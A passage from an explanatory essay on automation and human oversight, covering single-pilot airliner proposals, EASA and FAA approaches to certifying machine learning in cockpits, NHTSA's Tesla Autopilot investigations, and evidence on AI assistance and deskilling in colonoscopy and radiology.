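If all causes together gave a λ of 10⁻⁶ (an invented figure), the automation could fail in at most one emergency in a thousand and still stay within 10⁻⁹. Demonstrating that with 95 percent confidence by trial alone would take about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. Test flights can provide thousands of landings, but they cannot easily reproduce the bad weather, broken equipment and slumped pilots of real emergencies.

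With two pilots, the chance that unrelated illnesses strike both in the same hour is about λ², or 10⁻¹² in this example. The greater danger is a single cause that disables both, such as the loss of cabin pressure on Payne Stewart's Learjet. That is a good argument for adding emergency automation to aircraft with two pilots, but not for removing one of them.

The second pilot also does more than take over when the other is incapacitated, and the evidence on those other duties is less favorable to the unions. Near Amsterdam, even three pilots failed to notice that their speed was falling. But they were busy with a checklist, and a lone pilot would have had to do all the work. The captain of Air France 447 came back from his rest too late to make sense of the stall, which also shows how little a resting pilot may be able to contribute.

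### EASA's study and the position since

A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Center carried out the study for EASA. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes experiments on how flying alone in cruise affected pilots' workload, awareness and decisions, both in normal flight and after failures. The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" (African Pilot, June 2025). According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025), EASA took current cockpit designs as its reference and said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

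This is weaker than a finding that one pilot in cruise is dangerous, but it justifies the pause, because those who want to remove a safeguard should have to show that the flight stays as safe without it. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that before EASA reconsiders, cockpits will need systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide autonomous backups. A health monitor would have helped on Lufthansa 1140, where the automation kept flying the plane but alerted nobody to the copilot's condition.

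Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that growing traffic requires safety to keep improving, and that removing trained professionals from the cockpit would reduce it. It also expects the first proposal to lead to the second. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that the pilots' federation IFALPA called the study a validation of its concerns but "not a final verdict." The unions want to protect jobs, and airlines and manufacturers want to cut costs, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence without data. AFM.aero (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research despite the pause.

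Emergency automation has continued to spread in 2026 among small aircraft that are already allowed to fly with one pilot. In September, the FAA and EASA approved Autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, for use when the pilot is incapacitated (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). A system meant to replace a pilot on every flight has to meet a higher standard. Reliable Robotics, an American company, is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that would handle everything from taxiing to landing. The company told The Air Current that it is designing the system to meet the existing automatic landing standards in full because the system is for normal use. A pilot on board would supervise it at first, and a pilot on the ground would do so later.

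## Machine learning in the cockpit and the rules for it

The autothrottles, flight control computers and collision warnings in the earlier accidents followed rules that engineers had written. With machine learning, engineers write a procedure that derives the rules from examples. Supervised learning, the kind closest to approval in aviation, uses examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs in which someone has outlined the runway. A program compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to reduce the difference. The trained model can perform tasks that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as spotting a glider in a camera image.

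The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. A regulator can test a fixed model before it flies, but a model that keeps learning soon differs from the version that passed the test. The FAA expected learning AI to remain a research subject for more than three years. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) likewise recommends keeping the model fixed in early uses and limiting it to a defined operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions in which it may operate.

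### Why existing certification does not fit

To certify conventional software, a manufacturer breaks down the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system, then for each piece of software, and finally into code. At every step, an engineer can explain why the lower level satisfies the higher one. The FAA explains that machine-learned software cannot be broken down this way. Engineers can state what a runway detector must do, but they cannot derive a requirement for any one of its thousands of weights. They may also be unable to identify in advance how the detector could go wrong, which a conventional failure analysis requires.

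Traceable code helped investigators explain the accidents, though it did not prevent them. The Dutch Safety Board could list the four conditions from which the Turkish Airlines autothrottle inferred a landing, and the ATSB could show how a second spike got past the A330's 1.2-second filter. Airbus could then rewrite that part of the software. A neural network usually has no such part to rewrite. Its developers can retrain it with more examples, but this may also change its answers in situations it used to handle correctly.

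The training examples therefore serve partly as a specification. If the training images include no snow-covered runways, neither the written requirements nor the data determine what the detector should do over snow. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise says that a machine-learning model's behavior cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

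Regulators differ over how much of the existing rulebook suits machine learning. The FAA expects its general regulations, which require equipment to perform its function and fail only in acceptable ways, to be adequate for learned AI, but it considers the detailed software and hardware guidance inadequate. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* finds gaps in the small-airplane certification specifications themselves. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design that the existing rules did not foresee. EASA has also used special conditions for machine learning, and the FAA expects to write them for individual projects, so the disagreement may make little practical difference to a manufacturer.

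### Who decides, and in what conditions

EASA set out most of its approach in a concept paper, which reached Issue 2 in March 2024. The paper sorts AI systems by who makes and carries out decisions.

| Level | Role of the system | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or analyze | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
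| 2A and 2B | Cooperates or collaborates with the person, and can choose and carry out actions | Oversees everything, can override at any time and stays accountable |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts | None during the operation |

The levels describe a system's authority and don't measure how much pilots rely on it. A level 1 traffic detector leaves every decision to the pilot, but a pilot may come to depend on it and search the sky less, much as Skitka's students relied too heavily on their aid. EASA accepts that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it wants authorities to ask whether a person could realistically play the role the developer expects when something goes wrong.

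EASA also asks for two descriptions of the operating conditions. The operational domain applies to the whole system, while the operational design domain applies to the learned component and sets requirements for its data. They differ because the component receives information about the outside world through other equipment. Rain at the airport, for example, causes blur and low contrast in the images a runway detector receives. A dirty lens affects every image too, but would not appear in a description of the airport or the weather. EASA gives little guidance on how to get from one description to the other. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) tries to fill this gap.

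EASA proposes "learning assurance" to replace the broken chain of requirements. This covers all the planned work a developer does to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to new data, and be robust, meaning that it works in all foreseeable conditions. Developers therefore spend much of their effort showing that the data are correct, complete and representative.

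### A runway detector

EASA has tested parts of its guidance on a visual landing system from Daedalean, a Swiss developer. A simplified example with invented parameters shows what "complete" can mean. Suppose a camera has to find the runway during an approach, and its developer divides the operational design domain as follows.

| Parameter | Values in the domain | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
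| Light | Bright day, overcast, low sun ahead, dusk, night | 5 |
| Precipitation | None, light rain, heavy rain, snow | 4 |
| Runway slope | Downhill, level, uphill | 3 |
| Markings | Full set, basic set, worn, partly covered | 4 |
| Distance | Five bands between 5 kilometers and 300 meters | 5 |

The easiest test of coverage is whether each value appears somewhere in the data, which five well-chosen images could pass. A stricter test requires every pair of values to appear, such as dusk with heavy rain. There are 175 such pairs, and covering them takes at least 25 images because light and distance alone can combine in 25 ways. Covering every full combination takes 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 1,200 images.

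Data that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a dangerous combination of three. They might include images of low sun with light rain, light rain with worn markings, and low sun with worn markings, but none with all three. On an approach with all three, every parameter would be within its range, but glare from the wet surface could hide the remaining paint, and nobody would have tested the detector in these conditions.

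One image per combination is also far too few to measure reliability. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the detector misses fewer than one runway in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent images without a miss for each combination, or 3.6 million for all 1,200. Successive frames from one approach are nearly identical, so they hardly count as independent. The detector can also have a low overall failure rate and still fail often in rare conditions. If one combination makes up a thousandth of the test images and the detector fails on half of them, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

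The developer can add simulated images, but must then show that the detector responds to them as it does to real ones. The developer can also narrow the domain. Excluding snow cuts the number of combinations to 900, but the detector is then unavailable in winter weather, and the crew has to know this.

Even complete coverage includes only the listed parameters, and this table leaves out smoke, parallel taxiways and the painted cross that marks a closed runway. Conventional equipment has the same weakness, as the speed probes on Air France 447 showed.

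### Recognizing an unfamiliar input

Developers cannot test every combination of conditions, so a separate monitor can check in flight whether the current input resembles the model's training data. The simplest kind checks each parameter against its permitted range, so it would miss an unfamiliar combination of permitted values, such as a wet runway in low sun. A better monitor accounts for how the parameters vary together.

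Suppose the monitor measures the brightness of the sky and of the ground. Let x and y be how far each is from its average in the training data, in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between them. One common measure of how unusual a pair of values is, the Mahalanobis distance, is

D = √[ (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²) ].

Sky and ground usually brighten together, so this example uses ρ = 0.9. On a very bright day, with x = 2 and y = 2, the distance is about 2.1, which is unremarkable. Over snow beneath dark clouds, with x = −2 and y = 2, it is about 8.9. Each brightness is as far from its average as before, but the training data contain very few examples of this combination. Real images have far more than two relevant features, and a monitor can only compare the features that its designers chose or that another model learned. The detector's own confidence score is a poor substitute,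 because a network can give a high score to an image unlike anything in its training data.

A monitor makes mistakes too, and if approaches outside the domain are rare, most of its alarms may be false, as with terrain warnings under spoofing. This may be tolerable for a level 1 system, which can stop marking the runway and tell the pilot why. A system that is flying the aircraft needs a safe fallback. Handing control to the crew whenever the input looks strange would repeat the problem of the autopilot on Air France 447.

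The FAA is interested in runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a simpler backup when the learned system's output goes beyond a set limit. It also asks why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety. The reason is probably that a backup can be safe without being very useful. For example, a backup that always climbs away from the runway would usually keep the aircraft safe but could not land it.

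Conditions can also change for a whole fleet after approval. EASA wants authorities to ask how a developer will detect such changes. The FAA would deal with them through the same in-service safety program that covers conventional equipment. That program can be slow, as the response to satellite spoofing shows.

### Proving what a collision-avoidance network will do

A neural network can replace a large table like the one in ACAS X and use much less memory. But it only approximates the table, and engineers cannot check it entry by entry, so they need another way to rule out badly wrong answers between the points they tested.

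Mathematical proof is sometimes possible for this kind of network. Take a tiny network with one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 3. One unit computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, x − 1), and the output is a − b. Suppose the output must never exceed 1. Testing x = 0.5 or x = 2 gives a correct result but doesn't show that the values in between are safe. Considering the units separately can't rule out an output of 3 either, because a can be as high as 3 and b as low as 0.

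The proof has two cases, separated by the point where the second unit switches on. If x is 1 or less, b is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, the output is x − (x − 1), which is 1. The requirement therefore holds for every input, including untested ones. In the same way, engineers could try to prove that a network never advises a descent when another aircraft is just below.

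Verifying a network is difficult because each unit can be on or off. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verification program has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one. Collision avoidance is still one of the easier cases because its inputs are a few measured quantities, such as height difference and closing speed. A runway detector may have a million pixels as inputs, and nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show runways.

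A proof also covers only the network. It assumes the measured heights are right and does not guarantee that the crew will follow the advice. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, reports that AI has great potential for collision avoidance and autonomous flight control, but that it is uncertain how to use and certify it with confidence.

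### A ceiling on criticality

Regulators are also limiting how much harm a learned component could do. Aviation equipment has a development assurance level from A to E, based on how severe the effects of its failure would be. Level A is for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for no effect on safety. Higher levels require more rigorous development. In Issue 2, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, only at level D. It also rules out lowering the level assigned to items inside a learned component.

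An industry standard under development sets the same limit for aircraft. SAE International, an American engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, describes a first issue that covers only supervised models that stay fixed after training. For air traffic control software, the draft goes one level above EASA's initial limit.

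| | EASA | FAA | Draft industry standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned systems covered | Supervised and some unsupervised learning in Issue 2, with more techniques proposed in Issue 3 | Fixed models first, with models that learn in service left to research | Supervised, fixed models only |
| Criticality in aircraft | Level C at most, at first | Low criticality first, rising with experience | Level C at most |
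| Human factors | Part of the AI guidance | Existing rules, unless AI adds a new risk | Outside the first issue |

The ceiling is sensible, but it depends on classifying failures correctly. Before Air France 447, regulators rated the loss of airspeed as only "major," so a learned function whose failure had the same consequences could have qualified for level C. That rating relied on assumptions about pilots, so it is a weakness that the first issue of the industry standard omits human factors, although a subgroup is working on them.

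EASA and the FAA also describe the pilot's relationship with AI differently. EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming," while the FAA wants AI treated as a computer. The FAA says an AI system cannot be a copilot and that the designer remains responsible for what the system does. It is concerned that human-sounding language will lead pilots to expect human-like mistakes, although the system's modes and malfunctions are different. The accidents involving mode confusion support this concern. EASA's levels are still useful because they require a developer to specify who is supposed to act.

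### Rules still in draft

EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, they respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act and are meant to maintain the current level of safety. They contain general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics at levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would complete the task by applying these standards to individual parts of aviation.

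Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had still not published its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, so manufacturers still have to agree the requirements with EASA for each project.

EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds level 3 systems, which would allow operations with the responsible person elsewhere or absent altogether. It also adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. EASA is thus exploring unsupervised operation before the rules for assistance are final. That is reasonable for a research document, but developers should not take it as a sign that approval is near.

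The industry standard is also late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, contrasts EASA's expectation of fully autonomous airliners around 2050 with the FAA's refusal to predict when AI will be adopted. In its roadmap, the FAA did plan policy papers on particular uses for early 2026, and it thought that common methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It set no date for its formal advisory circulars. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (FAA, June 2026) calls for change "beyond incremental improvements," but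 it covers AI across the transportation system and does not withdraw the cautious approach to certifying aircraft.

### The first candidate, and the pilots' objections

The product closest to approval is probably PilotEye, a camera system from Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne that detects other traffic. AOPA says it supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment and also looks for birds, gliders and parachutes. It could fill a gap, since TCAS cannot detect anything without a working transponder. Daedalean is also developing a helicopter version, and both are meant to meet level C.

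The expected approval date for PilotEye has slipped. AIN's *Situational Intelligence* reported in June 2025 that the regulators had completed two of four audits and that approval should come by the end of the year. In October 2025 PilotEye was still going through certification with the FAA and EASA. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI program, as saying that an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026 and would undergo continuous safety assessment in service. No approval appears to have been announced since.

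Other cockpit systems are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 EASA chose 10 finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI projects. One finalist, FOR-DEC AI by Kairós Aeroespacial, organizes information for a crew facing a decision, compares the options and identifies what is uncertain.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, does not reject AI outright but wants AI systems to meet the same certification standards as other civil aviation systems. It also wants people to be able to examine how a system reaches its results, especially after a failure, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety functions. Unease extends beyond the ECA. CAPA reports that in an EASA survey on AI ethics in aviation, 66.7 percent of respondents rejected at least one of the scenarios presented.

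Developers reply that they can meet the regulators' standards. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told the journalist Alex Scerri in 2025 that certification had been "the big unsolved debate in aviation," but that the company had developed a method with EASA and the FAA. Kairós says that the pilot still makes the decisions and that the crew can trace the software's reasoning.

EASA and the ECA agree that AI must not lower safety expectations, but they disagree about what to do when nobody can fully explain a model. EASA's framework allows such models if the developer reduces the remaining risk in other ways, while the ECA would keep them out of safety functions. For a traffic detector that only points out other aircraft, EASA's position seems better. Extensive testing can show how often the detector misses an aircraft, and a pilot who keeps looking outside is no worse off when it does. The ECA's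 position is more persuasive for a system that steers, because a pilot may have only seconds to recognize a mistake, and investigators who cannot explain an accident will struggle to prevent another.

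## Driver assistance and AI assistants: how far the lessons carry

Aviation regulators have so far let machine learning advise pilots only in limited roles, but software that interprets camera images already steers millions of cars. Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla rates it as level 2 on an industry scale of automation from 0 to 5, which means the driver must supervise it constantly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than two and a half years investigating whether drivers were supervising it as required.

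### Eight seconds of warning

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier accidents. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyzes 16 such crashes, including a few into road maintenance trucks. All happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than one second before impact.

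In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact. Nine had received no reminder to pay attention until the last minute, and four of those nine received none at all. The car checked for attention by detecting hands on the wheel, so drivers could pass the check without watching the road.

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 250 meters in 8 seconds. A driver who reacts after two seconds and brakes hard can stop in about 130 meters, but one who waits for Autopilot to disengage has about 30 meters left. Even the crew of Air France 447 had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

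### What went wrong in 467 crashes

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the rest into three groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
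| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The frontal collisions included 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 collisions that investigators could time. In 82 percent of 135 cases, the driver braked in the last second or not at all.

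The accidental switch-offs resemble the Asiana accident at San Francisco. Turning the wheel firmly enough canceled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. Of 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off. The systems NHTSA tested from other manufacturers paused while the driver steered, then resumed by themselves.

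Keeping Autopilot to suitable roads and weather would have prevented only some of the crashes. In an earlier set of 106 crashes, NHTSA attributed about a quarter mainly to conditions that the owner's manual warns about, such as ice or roads other than limited-access highways. It attributed about half mainly to drivers doing too little. An attentive driver is also one of the conditions Autopilot was built for, but the car could not reliably detect whether the driver was paying attention.

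NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on attention with a system that was easy to switch on and did a lot by itself. It also found that the name "Autopilot" encourages drivers to trust the system too much. In regulatory and court cases over its more advanced system, Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. NHTSA responds that misuse does not rule out a defect if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. NHTSA has the better argument, for the same reason that Boeing could not rely on every crew to stop MCAS within four seconds.

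NHTSA's investigation found a pattern of avoidable crashes, but it does not establish that Autopilot is more dangerous per mile than driving by hand. Tesla's data have gaps because the company automatically learns of few crashes other than those that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable crash rate.

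### The recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its cars with Autopilot, about 2 million. The remedy was a software update that makes warnings more prominent, adds checks when a driver switches on Autosteer, and suspends the feature for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99 percent of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

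That figure measures how widely the update was delivered, not whether it worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which opened a new investigation on the day the old one closed, lists 20 crashes after the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, is also level 2. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into how the system performs in fog, glare and dust. The system relies on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for them. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA has evidence that the system can fail to detect poor visibility or warn too late. If the warning fails, the driver may not know that the car has reached the edge of its operating envelope and that they need to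 take over.

A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, reports 62 complaints and says many of the drivers in accidents said they had no warning. In April 2026, NHTSA closed another investigation, into the feature that moves a Tesla by remote control, because incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

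Since September 2026 Tesla has also run a small commercial service in Austin, Texas, with Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. This removes the problem of an inattentive driver, but the car must detect when it reaches its limits and respond by itself. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the vehicle (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

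### Safeguards that drivers don't have

Airline pilots qualify on each aircraft type and return regularly to the simulator, but drivers often learn what a car's new automation does by using it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that a software update may come with written notes but no exam. Even insiders can stop paying attention to the road. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote after a test drive that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

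An airline also decides where and how its crews may use the automation, though at Munich the airline's advice was part of the problem. A Tesla owner makes that decision alone, and the crashes on ice and unsuitable roads show that the car often let drivers use the automation in those conditions.

Investigation is weaker on the road too. Since 2021 manufacturers have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but reporting a crash does not mean it is investigated. The accident reports behind the earlier sections are public and explain the automation in detail. By contrast, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility case were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026)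 described the same obstacle. A crash in which a system was reportedly on was not necessarily caused by that system, and outsiders can't tell from redacted records whether it was.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

AI assistants in professional work usually give advice and leave the action to a person. Some of the best evidence on how this affects people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

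In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centers that had begun using such software routinely. They compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, before and after the centers introduced it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian trial that instead took the software away again. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, gives the Polish figures in full.

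| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013 in three phases: before, with and after AI |
| Successful detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| Rate with AI | Not compared | Experienced 26.7%, less experienced 39.5% |
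| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |

The Polish result may not be due to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that colonoscopies at the centers rose from 795 to 1,382 in the same period, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from those examined before, although the fall remained after statistical adjustment.

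The Norwegian trial found no loss of skill, and it was large enough to make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. After adjustment, the Polish doctors' odds of finding an adenoma fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The comparable ratio for the experienced Norwegians was 0.93, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade. Doctors might search less carefully while they are used to a prompt, then return to careful searching once they work without it. Or the Norwegian trial may have missed a decline in finding the smallest polyps, because it ignored those under 5 millimeters.

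Even a real loss might be worth accepting. In one randomized trial, AI raised the detection rate by 14.4 percentage points. If unassisted detection falls by 6 points, AI does more good than harm when doctors use it for a share p of patients such that

14.4p > 6(1 − p), or p > 0.29.

In the Polish centers, about 53 percent of later colonoscopies used AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so for doctors like them, no gain in detection would offset any loss of skill.

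*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) cites a study of students who practiced with generative AI. They did better during practice, but scored 17 percent worse on exams without it than students who had never used it. These students may never have acquired the skill, which is a different problem from an expert losing it.

### Following advice and ignoring it

Wrong advice misleads specialists as well as novices. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. The experiment shows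 that radiologists can be misled, but not how large the effect would be in a clinic, because real systems err far less often and no patient depended on the answers.

An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. These are the same kind of omission errors that Skitka's students made, though the sample was small and had an unusually high proportion of AI errors.

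Physicians have sometimes trusted the fluent advice of language models too much and sometimes made too little use of it. In one randomized trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a model on six written cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. In another trial, 50 physicians worked on difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a model long since superseded. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

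Telling physicians to trust the model less would have helped in the first trial but probably not in the second. They needed to know which answers to trust, and nothing on the screen showed which ones those were. In an earlier experiment, wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so some of the harm comes from how people take advice from anyone.

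The same review contains strong evidence that AI can help. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is narrow and the result is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but a physician checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results so far.

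### An envelope for a model that answers anything

A general-purpose language model has no stated operating envelope like an aircraft's. Its developer may publish test results and forbid some uses, but the model accepts almost any question from almost anyone and usually answers. An autopilot disconnects when it loses its speed data, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong.

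A hospital or law firm can still define an envelope for one use of the model. A hospital's might cover summaries of discharge letters in English for adult patients, provided that the full record is attached and a physician who has read it checks the summary. Like an aviation envelope, this specifies the environment, the inputs, the mode and the user's behavior. Anyone can then see that a letter about a child, or a summary made without the record, falls outside the envelope.

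Testing is the harder part. A use can stay within every written limit and still combine conditions in an unusual way that nobody tested, as with the runway detector in low sun on a wet runway. The hospital would also have to measure whether its physicians catch the errors. A hospital can neglect such testing even for a model with a narrow purpose. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

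### Who draws which lesson

Kahn and colleagues conclude from aviation that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. They compare Airbus's hard limits with Boeing's soft ones and find neither philosophy better in itself. They argue that either works if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to the crew, and that Boeing broke this rule with MCAS.

The conclusion is sensible, but the accidents cited don't really test the two philosophies of hard and soft limits. The Air France crew had already lost the hard limits when the plane stalled, and MCAS was not a soft limit on what the pilot could do. The accidents are better evidence for the narrower point that users need to be told when a system changes, which also applies to cars and chatbots that change overnight.

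Their military example is more telling, because two services ran similar air defense systems under opposite policies. The US Army trained crews to trust the Patriot missile system, and in 2003 the system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Navy trained crews of its Aegis system to rely on their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. Policies that favor either the machine or the person can therefore fail. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users and regular reviews of the rules. Another CSET paper, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), uses commercial aviation to argue that the agencies already responsible for each industry should govern AI there.

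Missy Cummings, a roboticist and former Navy fighter pilot, draws lessons about AI from self-driving cars. Among them are that coding errors replace driving errors, that AI's failures are hard to predict, and that maintaining a system matters as much as building it. She also writes that neither a self-driving car nor a chatbot understands its situation, but that a car's failure can be fatal, whereas a chatbot's may only produce nonsense. This difference is smaller when a physician acts on a chatbot's output, because an error could then harm a patient.

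In *If You Believe the Hype, We Should All Be Looking for Work*, Lutat, a Boeing 777 captain, finds that Cummings's points still hold if one replaces "AI" with "flight deck automation," and uses them to argue for keeping two pilots. Autopilot's record in cars suggests that having a person present is not enough, since every car involved had a driver.

### The argument from aviation

Put formally, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

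1. People who supervise automation that is usually right get worse at catching its errors.
2. Aviation has kept this risk low by defining conditions of use, training crews and investigating failures.
3. Driver assistance and AI assistants put people in the same position.
4. They therefore need the same safeguards.

There is good evidence from pilots, students, drivers and radiologists that human supervision of automation suffers. It is plausible that aviation's safeguards have helped, but their effect is impossible to isolate because much else in aviation improved at the same time.

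The comparison with cockpit automation holds better for cars than for language models. A driver, like a pilot, watches a machine that controls a moving vehicle, while someone reading a model's answer can usually take as long as they like. Language models also make mistakes often enough for users to learn some of their weaknesses, as the British air traffic controllers did with their warning tools. This difference from cockpit automation shrinks as models improve. Someone who asks 20 questions each working day will get two wrong answers a day if the error rate is one in ten, but about one every two years if it is one in 10,000.

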